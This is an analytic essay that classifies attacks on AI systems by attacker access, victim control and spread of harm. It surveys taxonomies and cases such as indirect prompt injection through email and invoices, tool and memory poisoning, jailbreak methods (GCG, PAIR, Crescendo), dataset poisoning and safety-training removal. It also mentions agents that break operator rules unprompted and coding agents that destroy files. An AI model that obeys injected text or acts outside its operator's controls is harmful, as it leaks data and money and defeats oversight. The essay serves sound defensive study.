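# Classifying attacks on AI systems by attacker access, victim control and spread of harm

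## What counts as an attack on an AI system, and why sort attacks on shared axes?

An attack on an AI system is a deliberate attempt to make the system do something its owner has not approved, such as misreading a road sign, handing over a private file or answering a request its provider has told it to refuse. The study of such attacks, called adversarial machine learning, began in the mid-2000s with spam filters and network intrusion detectors, and now extends to assistants that search a company's files and send mail on their own. Researchers have coined many names for attacks, including data poisoning, evasion, jailbreaking, prompt injection and tool poisoning. These names make attacks hard to compare because some describe where the attacker gets in, others how the trick works, and others what the attacker wants.

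A common set of axes is one remedy. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) compares attacks on three axes: attacker access (which parts of the system or its inputs the attacker can write to or query), victim agency, and impact scope (how far the harm spreads). Victim agency has the least settled meaning of the three. The entries in the paper's table mostly describe how independently the attacked system acts, but the term could equally mean how much control the harmed party keeps.

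### The parts of an AI system

A company might give its staff an email assistant that summarises incoming mail, finds old documents, drafts answers and, if a setting permits, sends them. An attacker could interfere with the assistant in eight places, the earliest of which exists long before the company switches it on.

That earliest place is the *training data*. A developer builds the language model at the core of the assistant by adjusting billions of numbers until the model predicts text well, and much of that text comes from the public web, where anyone can publish. The company may then train the model a little further on its own past correspondence. The result is the *model*, a file of numbers called weights, together with the code that runs it. Companies often download such files from public hubs, and a malicious file can run an attacker's code on the computer that loads it. Zhang and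 colleagues mention an incident involving malicious model files on the hub Hugging Face.

An employee types a *prompt* to the assistant, such as a request to summarise the morning's mail. The company has also written a *system prompt* with standing instructions, such as never to send salary data outside the firm. Both go into the *context window*, the text that the model takes in at one time before it answers. Almost everything else the assistant works with goes there too. Zhang and colleagues attribute a whole group of attacks to this mixing of instructions and data in one stream, because nothing enforces a boundary between them and the model handles conflicts according to tendencies learned in training.

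*Retrieval* is the step in which the assistant searches the mailbox and the shared drive and copies what it finds into the context window. A stranger who sends the company an email therefore has a way to put words in front of the model. *Tools* are the functions that the assistant can call, for instance to send a message or change a calendar. Many assistants connect to tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard that Anthropic introduced in November 2024 and that more than 10,000 public servers supported by December 2025. Under MCP each tool arrives with a description in ordinary language, and this description often goes straight into the context window, where it can steer the model as well as inform it. *Memory* holds notes that the assistant keeps from one session to the next. And the assistant may exchange messages with *other agents*, say a supplier's booking system. (An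 agent is an AI system that pursues a task over several steps by using tools.)

*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), defines the system about as broadly. Its definition covers the data, the model, the processes for training and deploying the model, and the surrounding software, including the private data and tools that a company connects to the model.

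### Five families of attack

Data poisoning changes what a model learns by inserting or altering training data. Its best-known result is the backdoor, a planted behaviour that appears only when a chosen trigger is present. Evasion instead changes an input so that an already trained model misclassifies it. For example, a spammer might respell the words that a filter detects, or someone might alter a stop sign so that a car's vision system classifies it as a speed limit sign.

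Jailbreaking means getting a model to produce what its provider has trained or configured it to refuse. Prompt injection uses text that a system should treat as data but follows as an instruction. The injection is direct if the user types it and indirect if it arrives in content the system reads, such as an email with a hidden line addressed to the assistant. Agentic exploitation covers attacks that work through an agent's tools, memory, installed components or interactions with other agents.

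These families overlap at several points. Zhang and colleagues separate prompt injection from jailbreaking by the attacker's objective, which is to take over the task in an injection and to get past the safety rules in a jailbreak. They add that the two often compound in practice, since an injection that takes over an agent may then make it use its tools unsafely.

### Attacks on AI, attacks by AI, and accidents

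*A Common Language for Computer Security Incidents* (Howard and Longstaff, 1998) defines an attack as "a series of steps taken by an attacker to achieve an unauthorized result", where "unauthorized" means not approved by the system's owner or administrator. The definition depends on intention and permission, and both matter for AI. An employee who jailbreaks the email assistant is attacking it, even though he is allowed to use it, because the people who run it have ruled out the result he wants. Sending the assistant hidden instructions is not an attack if a tester does it with the company's consent.

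*Can Machine Learning Be Secure?* (Barreno, Nelson and colleagues, 2006) uses "attack" only for something aimed at the learning system, and "intrusion" for something aimed at the computer system that the learner protects. By that definition, stealing the mail administrator's password is only an intrusion. The distinction is hard to apply to agents. Zhang and colleagues' examples of agentic exploitation include flaws in Cursor, a code editor with a built-in AI assistant. One of these was a path-traversal bug, an old kind of software error that lets someone reach files outside the folder they should be confined to. It seems reasonable to count such a case as an attack on an AI system when the attacker reaches the flaw through the AI's tools or through what it reads, and to leave the stolen password to ordinary security.

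Attacks carried out *with* AI are a different subject from attacks on AI systems. In phishing letters written by a language model, voice cloning and AI-run hacking campaigns, AI is the attacker's tool, and the victim may not own any AI. NIST's draft Cyber AI Profile also treats securing AI systems and thwarting AI-enabled cyberattacks as separate but overlapping areas. They overlap when an attacker uses one AI system to attack another, and such an attack is classified by the system it targets.

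A harder case is an AI system that does damage when nobody has attacked it. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), a joint document from the US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA, introduces the term "SI control incident" for this, where "SI" (super intelligence) is the agencies' label for advanced AI. In such an incident, an agent takes significant actions that break its operator's rules or controls, without direction from the operator or any adversary. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, a legal commentary on the document, distinguishes the system as target from the system as source, and notes that actions resulting from a prompt injection or a deliberate backdoor count as instructed.

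If the email assistant forwards the payroll file to an outside address because of a hidden instruction in an incoming email, the company has suffered an attack. It is a control incident if the assistant sent the file because that looked like the quickest way to finish its task. The file is leaked in both cases, and an investigator may need time to determine the cause. Plain inaccuracy is even less like an attack. Vassilev and colleagues exclude flaws that cause failures without an adversary, and the same limit makes sense here.

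### What a classification is for

Howard and Longstaff had a practical complaint. Many organisations were collecting records of computer break-ins, but nobody could combine or compare the records, because each organisation used its own terms. The pair drew on incidents reported between 1989 and 1997 to the CERT Coordination Center, a response team at Carnegie Mellon University that dates from the Internet Worm of 1988. They held a satisfactory classification to six tests, which they credited to a 1994 book by Edward Amoroso:

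- its categories do not overlap;
- together they cover every possibility;
- they are clear enough that the sorter is not left uncertain;
- repeated sorting gives the same result, whoever does it;
- people find the categories logical enough to adopt them;
- the scheme is useful.

Howard and Longstaff required only that a useful taxonomy give insight into the field. A security team will also want help with decisions, such as whether to spend money on screening incoming mail or on restricting what the assistant may send. A taxonomy that doesn't help with such choices is of limited value to the team. Howard and Longstaff did not expect any taxonomy to pass all six tests in full, writing that it approximates reality and will fall short somewhere.

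They bluntly criticized lists of attack names, which were then the popular way to classify attacks. One list they examined had 24 entries and another had 96. The entries overlapped (a virus may contain a logic bomb, and both were on the lists). Real attackers also combined methods, so a single attack belonged under several headings even when the headings were distinct. A list also doesn't show how one kind of attack relates to another.

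The five families above are a list of this sort. Suppose an email contains hidden text that gets the assistant to ignore its safety rules and then send a file. One analyst might classify this as prompt injection, a second as jailbreaking and a third as agentic exploitation, and none of them would be wrong. Yet all three could agree that the attacker had write access only to incoming mail, that the assistant sent the file without anyone's review, and that the harm reached the people whose data was in the file. The main argument for axes is that people who disagree about an attack's name can still agree on its position.

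Using several axes does not guarantee a good classification, though. Howard and Longstaff also reviewed a scheme by Carl Landwehr and colleagues that sorted security flaws by how they got into a program, when they did so, and where they sat. They judged it "primarily a sophisticated list". Some of its terms had no agreed definition, actual attacks fell into several categories at once, and the three dimensions had little logical connection with each other. Howard and Longstaff instead described an attack as a chain in which an attacker uses a *tool* to exploit a *vulnerability*, which permits an *action* on a *target*, which brings an *unauthorized result*. Each link has its own set of options and leads to the next. Access, control and spread follow a somewhat similar order, from what the attacker could reach at the start, to what anyone could do to stop the attack while it ran, to where the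 damage went. This supports using the three axes, provided the entries on each can be defined well enough for other people to apply them.

### Eight classes from three distinctions

The first influential attempt to sort attacks on learning systems also used axes. Barreno and colleagues proposed it in 2006, using a network-intrusion detector as their running example. *The security of machine learning* (Barreno, Nelson and colleagues, 2010) developed it using a spam filter. Each of the three axes is a question about the attack with two possible answers.

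The first concerns *influence*. A causative attack alters training through control over some of the training data, while an exploratory attack leaves training alone and exploits the mistakes that the trained system already makes. The next is about the *security violation*. An integrity attack gets something harmful past the filter, and an availability attack makes the system unusable, usually by having it block legitimate items. The last is *specificity*: a targeted attack concerns one particular item, and an indiscriminate attack a broad class of items. Since any answer to one question can go with any answer to the others, there are two times two times two, or eight, classes. The spam filter supplies an example of each:

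| | Integrity | Availability |
|---|---|---|
| Causative, targeted | Mis-train the filter to pass one particular spam message | Mis-train the filter to block one particular legitimate message |
| Causative, indiscriminate | Mis-train it to pass any one of several spam messages | Mis-train it to block normal mail broadly |
| Exploratory, targeted | Disguise one chosen spam message | Flood one chosen inbox |
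| Exploratory, indiscriminate | Disguise any spam message | Flood any of several inboxes |

In an example from the top left cell, a spammer plans to send the line "What watch do you want? Really, buy it now!" He first sends harmless mail containing "Watch what you buy now! Do you really want it?" The two lines use the same words, so a filter that only counts words gives both the same score. If the filter retrains on the harmless version before the campaign starts, it learns to let the spam through.

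The scheme was useful in the stricter sense, because its axes helped match attacks to defences. In the 2006 paper, Barreno and colleagues suggested countering causative attacks with regularisation, a mathematical penalty that stops the learner from fitting odd data too closely, and exploratory attacks by hiding information about the system. They called this part of the paper speculative. In the 2010 version, the axes also defined a game between attacker and defender. The influence axis determined which moves the attacker could make, and the other two determined which of the filter's errors were harmful.

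In *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2011), Huang, Joseph and colleagues added privacy to the taxonomy as a third kind of violation, bringing the number of classes to twelve. It covers attackers who use a filter's responses to work out confidential information about its users. They also described specificity as a continuous spectrum, which they divided in two for simplicity.

The greater difficulty is that Barreno and colleagues considered only systems that sort things into two classes, harmful and benign. On their axes, the email with the hidden instruction is exploratory because it does not touch training. Integrity is the nearest fit because the email gets something harmful past a safeguard, and the attack is targeted if the sender has one company in mind. That puts it in the same cell as a disguised spam message. None of the axes shows that the spam wastes a moment of a reader's time while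 the hidden instruction may cause the company to lose its payroll file.

### The five-level table of 2026

Zhang and colleagues built their table around that difference. Existing benchmarks and checklists, they observed, mostly set attack types side by side, and they wanted to show how attacks change once a model can act as well as answer. (NIST, MITRE and OWASP maintain schemes of their own, and NIST (2026) released a draft revision focused on agents on 9 November.) The table has five levels:

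| Level | Attack class | Years | Attacker access | Victim agency | Impact scope | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Direct prompt injection | 2022–2023 | Direct model input | Passive output | Single output | Goal hijacking, prompt leaking |
| 2 | Jailbreaking | 2023–2024 | Crafted adversarial input | Active instruction following | Session-level state | GCG, PAIR, Crescendo |
| 3 | Indirect prompt injection | 2023–2025 | Third-party content | Model retrieves, system acts | Persistent state changes | PoisonedRAG, data theft from Slack AI |
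| 4 | Agentic exploitation | 2024–2026 | Tool chains, MCP servers | Agent plans and acts autonomously | Cascade across systems | Tool poisoning, EchoLeak, remote code execution in Cursor |
| 5 (emerging) | Multi-agent system | 2025 onwards | Messages between agents | Delegated autonomy | Cascade across organisations | Exploiting trust between agents |

Goal hijacking diverts an application from its task, and prompt leaking extracts its hidden instructions. GCG uses an automated search to find a string of characters that, when added to a forbidden request, makes a model comply. PAIR has a second model rewrite the request until it works, and Crescendo approaches the forbidden subject gradually over several turns of conversation. PoisonedRAG plants five documents per target question in the collection that a system searches, and succeeded more than 90% of the time in its creators' tests. Tool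 poisoning hides instructions in a tool's description, where the model reads them and the user does not. The closest real example to an attack on the company's email assistant is EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, rated 9.3 out of 10 for severity, through which an attacker could extract data without the user clicking on anything.

The fifth level has weaker support than the others. It is based on a few early studies, and Zhang and colleagues ask readers to treat it more as a prediction than as an established threat.

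They also call the levels "partly orthogonal", meaning partly independent of each other. Several can occur together, and an agent may be exposed to tool poisoning on its first day in service without any attacker having worked up through levels 1 to 3. The term fits the columns even better. If the email assistant can only write summaries and keeps no memory, a hidden instruction in a message will spoil one summary and do no further harm. That attack has the access of level 3 and the scope of level 1. The rows can't record this combination because each has just one entry per axis, which implies that indirect prompt injection always leads to persistent changes. This is a good reason to use the columns separately, and to treat the rows' implied claim that attacks escalate on all three axes together as still to be tested.

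Two people sorting attacks would also have trouble applying some of the entries consistently. "Direct model input" and "crafted adversarial input" look like different kinds of access, but in both cases a user typically types into the same box, and the crafted input is just worded more cunningly. Zhang and colleagues describe victim agency in three steps in their text, but the table has five entries for it. A scheme needs firmer definitions than these to be repeatable.

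The table omits two of the five families, training-time poisoning and classical evasion. It covers how people manipulate generative systems already in use, so it has no row for poisoning and lacks the entire causative half of the 2006 scheme. Zhang and colleagues discuss poisoning elsewhere in their review but don't place it on the axes. (PoisonedRAG is not an exception, because it changes the documents that a system looks up and leaves the model's training untouched.) The table also has no row for classical evasion, such as the disguised spam and the altered stop sign, although the field began with these attacks.

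A classification of attacks on AI in general has to include both families. Adding them will take more than two extra rows, because the access column has no entry for writing into training data and a spam filter has hardly any agency to record. The harm from a poisoned model may also appear months after the attacker has finished, in companies the attacker has never heard of.

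## What does the attacker need to be able to reach?

The access column in the table by Zhang and colleagues has no entry for training data or the model file. A fuller list has six channels, which differ in what the attacker writes to, who normally guards it and how hard it is to get in.

### Six channels

*Input access* is the ability to put one's own prompt, image or object in front of the system. On a public chatbot it costs almost nothing. Zhang and colleagues give a price of $2.50 per million input tokens (a token is a word or part of one) for GPT-5.4, an OpenAI model that newer ones have since overtaken. The provider guards this channel with account checks, rate limits and filters, but can't close it because paying customers use it too. The company's email assistant is harder to reach because only staff can type to it, so an outsider needs a stolen login or a willing employee. A car's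 camera takes its input from the street, where a sticker on a stop sign may be enough.

*Content access* covers the pages, emails and documents that the system will read while it works for somebody else. The assistant's owner often has no control over them. *SoK*, a survey of attacks on agents (Dehghantanha, 2026), puts people with this access in their own class, "malicious content provider", and points out that they need not be users of the agent. Anyone can email the company, but changing documents in a closed collection, such as the company's shared drive, may take an insider.

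An attacker with *tool access* can write to something that the agent installs or calls, such as a tool's code, its description, a software package or a skill (a packaged set of instructions for one kind of job). The registry that distributes the component and whoever approves its installation can block the attack. *Taming OpenClaw* (2026), a security analysis of the autonomous agent OpenClaw, separates attackers who only plant external content from those who distribute trojanised plugins or compromise a community package repository. The second group may be able to run their own code as the system starts up. Publishing a malicious package is easy, but getting the victim to install it is harder. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (Kim, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes one way to do it: models sometimes generate names of packages that don't exist, and attackers register malicious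 packages under those names. MCP, a protocol for connecting agents to tools, had no authentication for its first four months.

*Message access* covers the agent's stored memory and the messages it receives from other agents. Usually the agent itself controls what enters its memory by deciding what to save. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026) assumes that the attacker cannot edit the memory store, and so must get the agent to save something during a normal task and also determine what it saves. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) cites an attack called MINJA that did this using only ordinary queries, and planted its entries 98.2% of the time. To forge messages, an attacker needs control of an agent that the victim's agent already deals with, or a message system that doesn't check who is sending.

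*Training-data access* is poorly guarded at web scale, though developers and dataset publishers try to protect the data. Some publishers distribute a dataset as a list of web addresses, and Vassilev and colleagues explain that an attacker may be able to buy some of the listed domains and replace their content. Zhang and colleagues put the cost of poisoning 0.01% of LAION-400M this way at about $60, which covers about 40,000 of its 400 million captioned images. A company that trains its assistant further on past correspondence may give attackers this access for free, since any stranger who writes to the company adds to that correspondence.

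*Model access* means being able to change the weights or the code. It makes sense to include the system prompt and the settings, since the same people manage them. Dehghantanha likewise counts the weights and system prompt among the parts whose compromise undermines the security of the whole system. Model access is probably the hardest channel to obtain when a model runs only on its developer's servers. If the weights are downloadable, anyone can change their own copy. In the 2023 BadLlama experiment, researchers removed the safety training from their copy of a Llama model for under $200. An altered copy is enough for an attacker who wants forbidden answers, but an attacker who wants to harm a company that runs the model still has to get the company to load the altered file.

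### NIST's two lists of capabilities

Vassilev and colleagues keep separate lists for predictive systems, which classify or score things as a spam filter does, and for generative ones. There are six capabilities on the predictive list and four on the generative list. They fit the six channels unevenly:

| Channel | Predictive systems | Generative systems |
|---|---|---|
| Input | Testing data control; query access | Query access |
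| Content | No entry | Resource control |
| Tool | Source code control (third-party libraries) | No entry of its own |
| Message | No entry | No entry of its own |
| Training data | Training data control; label limit | Training data control |
| Model | Model control; source code control (the algorithm) | Model control |

Testing data control is the power to alter the items that a finished model will process, and query access is the power to submit items and receive the model's outputs. Both use the input channel, but an attacker with only testing data control may not see the output. Someone who alters a stop sign may never learn how the car classified it, while a customer of a cloud service sees every result. Of the two, only query access is on the generative list, and the amount of access varies by service. Some services let the customer adjust how the model selects words and return the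 probabilities behind them, while others return only the text.

Unlike the other items on the list, label limit is something the attacker lacks, so it is best treated as a restriction on training-data access. In supervised learning, each training example has a label, such as "spam" or "harmless". A poisoner who controls the labels can add a spam message labeled "harmless". In what Vassilev and colleagues call clean-label poisoning, the attacker has no such control and must use examples that someone else labels.

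Resource control, which appears only on the generative list, is the ability to modify documents or web pages that the model will take in while running. An analyst could extend it to a tool's description or a stored note, since the model reads those too, but not to a tool's code, which runs without the model reading it. The defenses also differ, since a mail filter may catch a hostile email but doesn't affect which plugins the IT department approves. Vassilev and colleagues discuss third-party plugins under supply-chain risks, but their list has no matching capability. These seem good enough reasons to give tools and messages their own channels.

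Fine-tuning services are a borderline case. A developer lets customers upload examples and trains a private copy of the model on them. Vassilev and colleagues class this as model control because the parameters change, but the customer writes only the training examples. Ten hostile examples were once enough to jailbreak GPT-3.5 Turbo, now an old model. Without a rule, two careful people could classify this case differently. A workable rule is to record what the attacker writes and leave out what changes as a result. Under that rule, fine-tuning through a service is training-data access.

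### What the attacker knows, tries and spends

An attacker who can't change a component may still benefit from seeing it. Vassilev and colleagues note this for data, code and parameters, and cover it separately as attacker knowledge. A white-box attacker knows the system fully, including its architecture and training data. A black-box attacker knows little or nothing beyond what queries reveal. A gray-box attacker has partial knowledge, such as the architecture but not the parameters.

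Villa, Kohno and colleagues (2026), in *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI*, write the separation into a formal game between an attacker and an AI system. A set called ATK holds the attacker's capabilities, and each label in it switches on one kind of move:

- With *inject_learn*, the attacker may replace the data in a round of training.
- With *see_model*, he may look at the trained model.
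- With *black_box*, he may query the model as he likes before he commits himself.
- With *inject_infer*, he may choose the surrounding material that the model reads along with the prompt.

In this game, the attacker always chooses the final prompt and wins if the system's answer fails a test of being correct, useful and harmless. The game excludes trivial wins, such as training a model to say that elephants can fly and then asking it whether they can. Seeing the model has its own label, so the game can describe an attacker who rewrites training data without knowing anything about the model's internals. In Villa and colleagues' comparison of attacks, the knowledge entry for data poisoning is a dash.

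An attacker can have wide access to a system but little knowledge of its model, or the reverse. The distributor of a trojanised plugin in *Taming OpenClaw* may execute code on the victim's machine without seeing the language model's internal workings. Someone who has downloaded an open-weight model can inspect all its weights but cannot write to anyone else's assistant.

Published tables often combine an attacker's access with their knowledge or persistence. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) has a single column for "Access and knowledge". One entry describes an attacker who "can submit many queries and optimize based on responses", which combines input access with persistence, while another describes only access, in this case the ability to influence training or evaluation data. Such a column makes it hard to tell whether two attackers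 differ in what they can reach or in how hard they try.

The same mixing explains why Zhang and colleagues list "direct model input" and "crafted adversarial input" separately, although both arrive through the prompt box. Their crafted examples differ in the knowledge and effort they require. GCG calculates its string from gradients, which show how small changes to the text would shift a model's answer. The attacker therefore needs to see the full internals of some model, though not necessarily the target, because the strings often work on other models too. PAIR needs only queries, fewer than twenty of them, and Crescendo needs only patience. Both rows should list input access, with the differences recorded in separate notes.

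*Talk is (Not) Cheap* (2026) usefully separates attacks from the methods used to find them. It sorts 2,521 groups of attacks on language models into a tree with 507 end points, 77 of which are reserved for methods of finding attacks, such as GCG and PAIR. It classifies a string found by GCG by how the string works.

Money is an equally poor guide to access. Sending an email costs nothing, gaining control of a small share of a large image collection costs $60, and removing safety training costs up to $200, but these prices do not rank the attacks by power. Prices can also change suddenly. If a dataset publisher began checking each file against a stored fingerprint, the $60 method would stop working, but poisoned data would be just as useful to an attacker. The distinction is useful to a defender because the company can stop its assistant from reading strangers' email but cannot influence their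 skill or budget.

### Comparing attackers by what they can reach

Let *A* be the set of components that one attacker can write to and *B* the set for another. The second attacker has at least as much access as the first only if *B* contains everything in *A*. This comparison is stricter than ranking the channels from a typed prompt at the bottom to the model's weights at the top.

Suppose one attacker can edit a supplier's web page that the company's assistant reads, and another is an employee who can type prompts to the assistant. The editor can reach {content} and the employee can reach {input}. Neither set contains the other, so neither attacker is stronger.

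The difference matters because the editor and the employee can each do things the other can't. The editor can get instructions into a session that the finance director has opened, where the assistant can search the director's files. The employee can't reach that session, but he can ask the assistant for something its provider forbids, read the refusal and quickly try fifty rewordings. The editor sees no answers and has to wait until somebody asks about the supplier. An employee who could also edit the page would have the set {input, content} and would be a stronger attacker than either.

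Mathematicians call this kind of ordering a partial order because it leaves some pairs unranked. Rowe, Guttman and Liskov reach the same conclusion from the defender's side in *Measuring Protocol Strength with Security Goals*. They study protocols, the rules by which computers exchange messages securely, and call one system at least as secure as another if every attack that works against it also works against the other. Usually neither system meets this standard, because each blocks an attack that the other allows. A single numerical score for security would rank them anyway, so Rowe and colleagues expect almost any such score to mislead.

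Six channels give 2⁶ − 1 = 63 possible non-empty sets, which form 1,953 pairs. A pair can be ranked only if one set contains the other. In that case each channel is in neither set, only the larger one, or both, which gives 3⁶ = 729 combinations. Subtracting the 64 in which the sets are equal and the 63 in which only the smaller is empty leaves 602 ranked pairs. The other 1,351, about 69%, have no ranking. Real attackers are not spread evenly over the 63 sets, so the share among them may be different. But two attackers who each have a single, different channel can never be ranked, so numbering the channels from 1 to 6 for a calculation adds an order that isn't there.

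Attackers with model access differ in what else they can reach. An engineer who controls the code around the assistant can rewrite its memory, swap its tools and put any text in the context window. His set should list all those channels, so it contains the web editor's set. Someone who has only uploaded an altered weights file to a public hub has a much smaller set, because he can't type to the company's assistant or add a page to what it reads. Kim and colleagues put attackers who can reach "some or all components inside the agent" into one class, the internal adversary, and describe it as the strongest assumption. That is right for an attacker who reaches all the components, but it may not be for one who reaches a single component.

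The channel names are also shorthand. Two people who edit different web pages both have content access, but if the assistant reads only one of the pages, only that page's editor is a threat to it. Where the detail matters, the set should list the specific page, mailbox or package.

### Access when the attack is prepared and when it runs

Kim and colleagues sort attackers into three classes by their access when the attack executes, deliberately leaving out the access they had while developing it. An external adversary can only manipulate outside material that the agent may retrieve, a user-level adversary can write to the agent's input, and an internal adversary has access to the agent's own components. Model poisoning and memory poisoning both fall in the internal class, which Kim and colleagues consider the most severe but also less practical.

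The time at which an attack is sorted matters a great deal if somebody plants the attack early and it takes effect late, but makes no difference if the attack is over in a minute. Suppose a stranger emails the company in March. The assistant summarises the message and, because of how it is worded, saves a note to its memory that copies of contracts should also go to an outside address. In April an employee asks the assistant to send out a contract, and a copy goes to that address too, even if the stranger has done nothing since March.

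This attacker prepared the attack with content access, by sending one email. When the attack executes, the hostile text is in the agent's memory, which is where Kim and colleagues place internal adversaries. Classified by execution instead of preparation, the attacker seems to move from the most constrained class to the most powerful one without doing anything further. A company that took "less practical" at face value might then neglect an attack that anyone with an email account can attempt. *From Storage to Steering* (2026), a study of how planted memories redirect an agent's choice of tools, assumes a similarly limited attacker, who has one or a few turns of conversation, or supplies some text that the agent processes, and has no involvement afterwards.

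Kim and colleagues define memory poisoning as *direct* manipulation of the memory, and someone who can do that is an insider of sorts. But their classes have no place for attacks that manipulate the memory indirectly. They leave assumptions about development to their discussion of attack methods, but that discussion mostly covers how attackers write hostile text, whether by hand, by automated search or with small models trained for the purpose.

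Sorting by execution is still useful to someone who builds run-time defences, because it shows where the hostile text enters the current task. A filter on the mail that arrives in April will find nothing wrong, so the defence has to check what comes out of memory. Preparation matters more for working out who could have mounted the attack and which entry point to close.

Cryptographers addressed this problem earlier by including time in their descriptions of attackers. *Modeling and Analyzing Security in the Presence of Compromising Adversaries* (Basin and Cremers, 2010) describes an attacker by what kind of data he obtains, whose data it is and when he obtains it. One of its rules lets him steal long-term keys only after a session has ended. A protocol that still keeps the session's secrets safe has perfect forward secrecy, which many modern protocols are designed to provide. Recording only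 that "the attacker has the keys" isn't enough to describe this property, because it depends on when he obtained them.

Chu proposes classifying attacks on AI agents along a time axis, according to whether they take effect within one call to the model, within one session or across sessions. A further class includes hostile material in the weights or training data. None of the benchmarks in Chu's survey, which covers work up to April 2026, tests attacks that cross sessions or belong to the last class. *Beyond Handcrafted Security* (August 2026) includes a memory scenario, but the evaluated interaction starts with the memory already contaminated. It therefore tests how an agent behaves with contaminated memory, but not how easily an outsider could have contaminated it.

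The simplest remedy is to record access in two entries. One lists what the attacker had to obtain, and when. The other lists where his material is when the harm occurs. The stranger's email counts as content access at preparation and message access at execution. A typed jailbreak is input access in both entries. A backdoor usually needs training-data access first and input access later, to present the trigger. Comparisons of strength should use only what the attacker had to obtain. An administrator who edits the assistant's memory directly has the same execution entry as the stranger, but he needed message access from the start, while the stranger needed only the company's email address.

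## Who is the victim, and how much control does the victim keep?

The second column in the 2026 table, victim agency, should describe the victim, as access describes the attacker, but it isn't obvious who the victim is. Zhang and colleagues define victim agency as a progression from "passive content consumption" through "active instruction following" to "autonomous multi-step execution with tool permissions". None of these phrases describes a person whose money or data the system has given away.

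### Two readings of victim agency

*System autonomy* is how far the attacked system acts without a person deciding each step, and *retained control* is what the harmed party can still do about the attack. Retained control often falls as autonomy rises. An email assistant that only drafts replies has little autonomy, and the employee can read each draft before it is sent. If the assistant sends the replies itself, it has more autonomy and the employee can no longer read them first.

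The control a victim keeps doesn't always depend on how autonomous the system is. A spam filter only sorts mail, but if somebody has poisoned it so that it silently deletes a customer's order, the company can't do anything about an order it never learns of. Conversely, a user can keep a good deal of control over a highly autonomous agent. In *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) built and tested YoloFS, a file system for coding agents. The agent runs commands without stopping for permission, but YoloFS holds its changes to files in a staging area until the user accepts them. On 11 tasks with hidden destructive side effects, the agent noticed and reversed the damage in 8, and in the other 3 the user could still reject the changes.

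*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) also distinguishes autonomy from agency. Autonomy is how far a developer designs an agent to operate without its user, and agency is the agent's capacity to act intentionally, which depends partly on its tools. An agent that runs a calculator all day unsupervised has high autonomy and low agency, while one that has many tools but keeps asking for feedback has low autonomy and high agency. The phrase "autonomous multi-step execution with tool permissions" combines the two.

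In a classification of attacks, victim control is better defined as the control the victim keeps than as the system's autonomy. This definition makes the victim a person or an organisation, and it separates harms that someone could have stopped from harms that nobody could. System autonomy is still worth noting because it explains how a line of hidden text led to a payment or a deleted file.

### Who the victim is

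An attack on an AI system can have at least four kinds of victim: the user, the organisation that deploys the system, the company that provides the model, and third parties. Dehghantanha lists what an attacker can damage: sensitive data, the credentials an agent holds, the machines it runs on, and the integrity of its behaviour. These belong to different people. A stolen access key or an inflated computing bill harms the deploying organisation, but a leaked payroll file mostly harms the employees named in it.

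The user is the attacker in both jailbreaks and direct prompt injections, but the two differ in whose limits the user evades. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) gives the example of a user who gets an agent to reveal a company's pricing algorithm. That might be fine during an internal audit, but here it conflicts with the deployer's instructions, so it is a direct injection. Help with building a bioweapon is off limits in every context, so a request for it is a jailbreak. The first victim is therefore the deploying organisation in the injection and usually the model provider in the jailbreak. Anyone the user then harms with the answer is a third party.

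In indirect prompt injection, the user has asked for something legitimate and is a victim. The user is also a victim in the attacks that Ryu, Chung and colleagues (2026) designed in *Beware EviLLM*. In one version, the attacker logs in to a programmer's ChatGPT account with a stolen password and edits the Custom Instructions, a setting that adds text to every prompt, so that the model writes code with security holes. In another, a malicious browser extension does the tampering. Seven of eight participants failed to notice the holes in the first version, and 10 of 13 failed to notice them in the second. The people who later run the program are also victims, and they may never have used ChatGPT.

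| Attack | Attacker | First victim | Others at risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak | The user | Model provider | People the user harms with the answer |
| Direct prompt injection | The user | Deploying organisation | Its customers, if their data comes out |
| Indirect prompt injection | Whoever wrote the content | The user | The organisation; people whose data the system holds |
| Tampering through a stolen account | Whoever has the login | The user | People who run the resulting code |

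An analyst has to identify the victim before recording how much control the victim has. A user who jailbreaks a model can review, stop and repeat everything in his session, but he is the attacker. If he later defrauds someone, that person is the victim and has no control over the session.

### Four levels of control, with one invoice

Suppose the company from the earlier examples has an agent that pays its suppliers. A fraudster emails an invoice that looks like one from a regular supplier. Hidden text in it tells the agent that the supplier's bank account has changed, and the agent uses the new number. What the company can do next depends on how it has set up the agent and the payment:

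1. *Review before any effect.* The agent prepares the payment, and a clerk has to release it. If she compares the account number with the supplier's record, no money moves.
2. *Interrupt.* The agent schedules the payment for five o'clock and the clerk can cancel it until then. Nobody asks her to look, so she has to notice the problem herself.
3. *Only undo.* The payment leaves at once. The company finds out when the real supplier complains, and its bank manages to recall the money.
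4. *Cannot undo.* The payment leaves at once and the bank has no way to recall it.

At the fourth level, hidden text in the same invoice could instead tell the agent to email the fraudster a list of the company's suppliers and their account numbers. Once the agent sent the list, the company could not get it back, even with a bank's help.

The levels describe the control available at one moment, and a victim can skip levels as control is lost. If a clerk releases a payment by mistake and the bank won't return it, the company goes straight from the first level to the fourth. An analyst should therefore record both the review and what control remains if it fails. The level also varies by victim. The supplier waiting for its money had no chance to review or interrupt anything, but the company can put things right by paying again.

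Victims cannot always undo the harm. Zhong and colleagues collected 290 public reports of coding agents misusing files, from February 2024 to March 2026. Where the reports showed whether the victim could recover, 31% of the harms were easy to reverse, 29% took substantial effort and 40% were at least partly permanent. Some losses were permanent because there was no backup, and others were permanent by nature, such as a leaked credential, which Zhong and colleagues say "cannot be unread". Victims also have to notice the harm before they can undo it. Among the cases where the user's awareness was known, the user noticed only later in 10% and never noticed in 8%.

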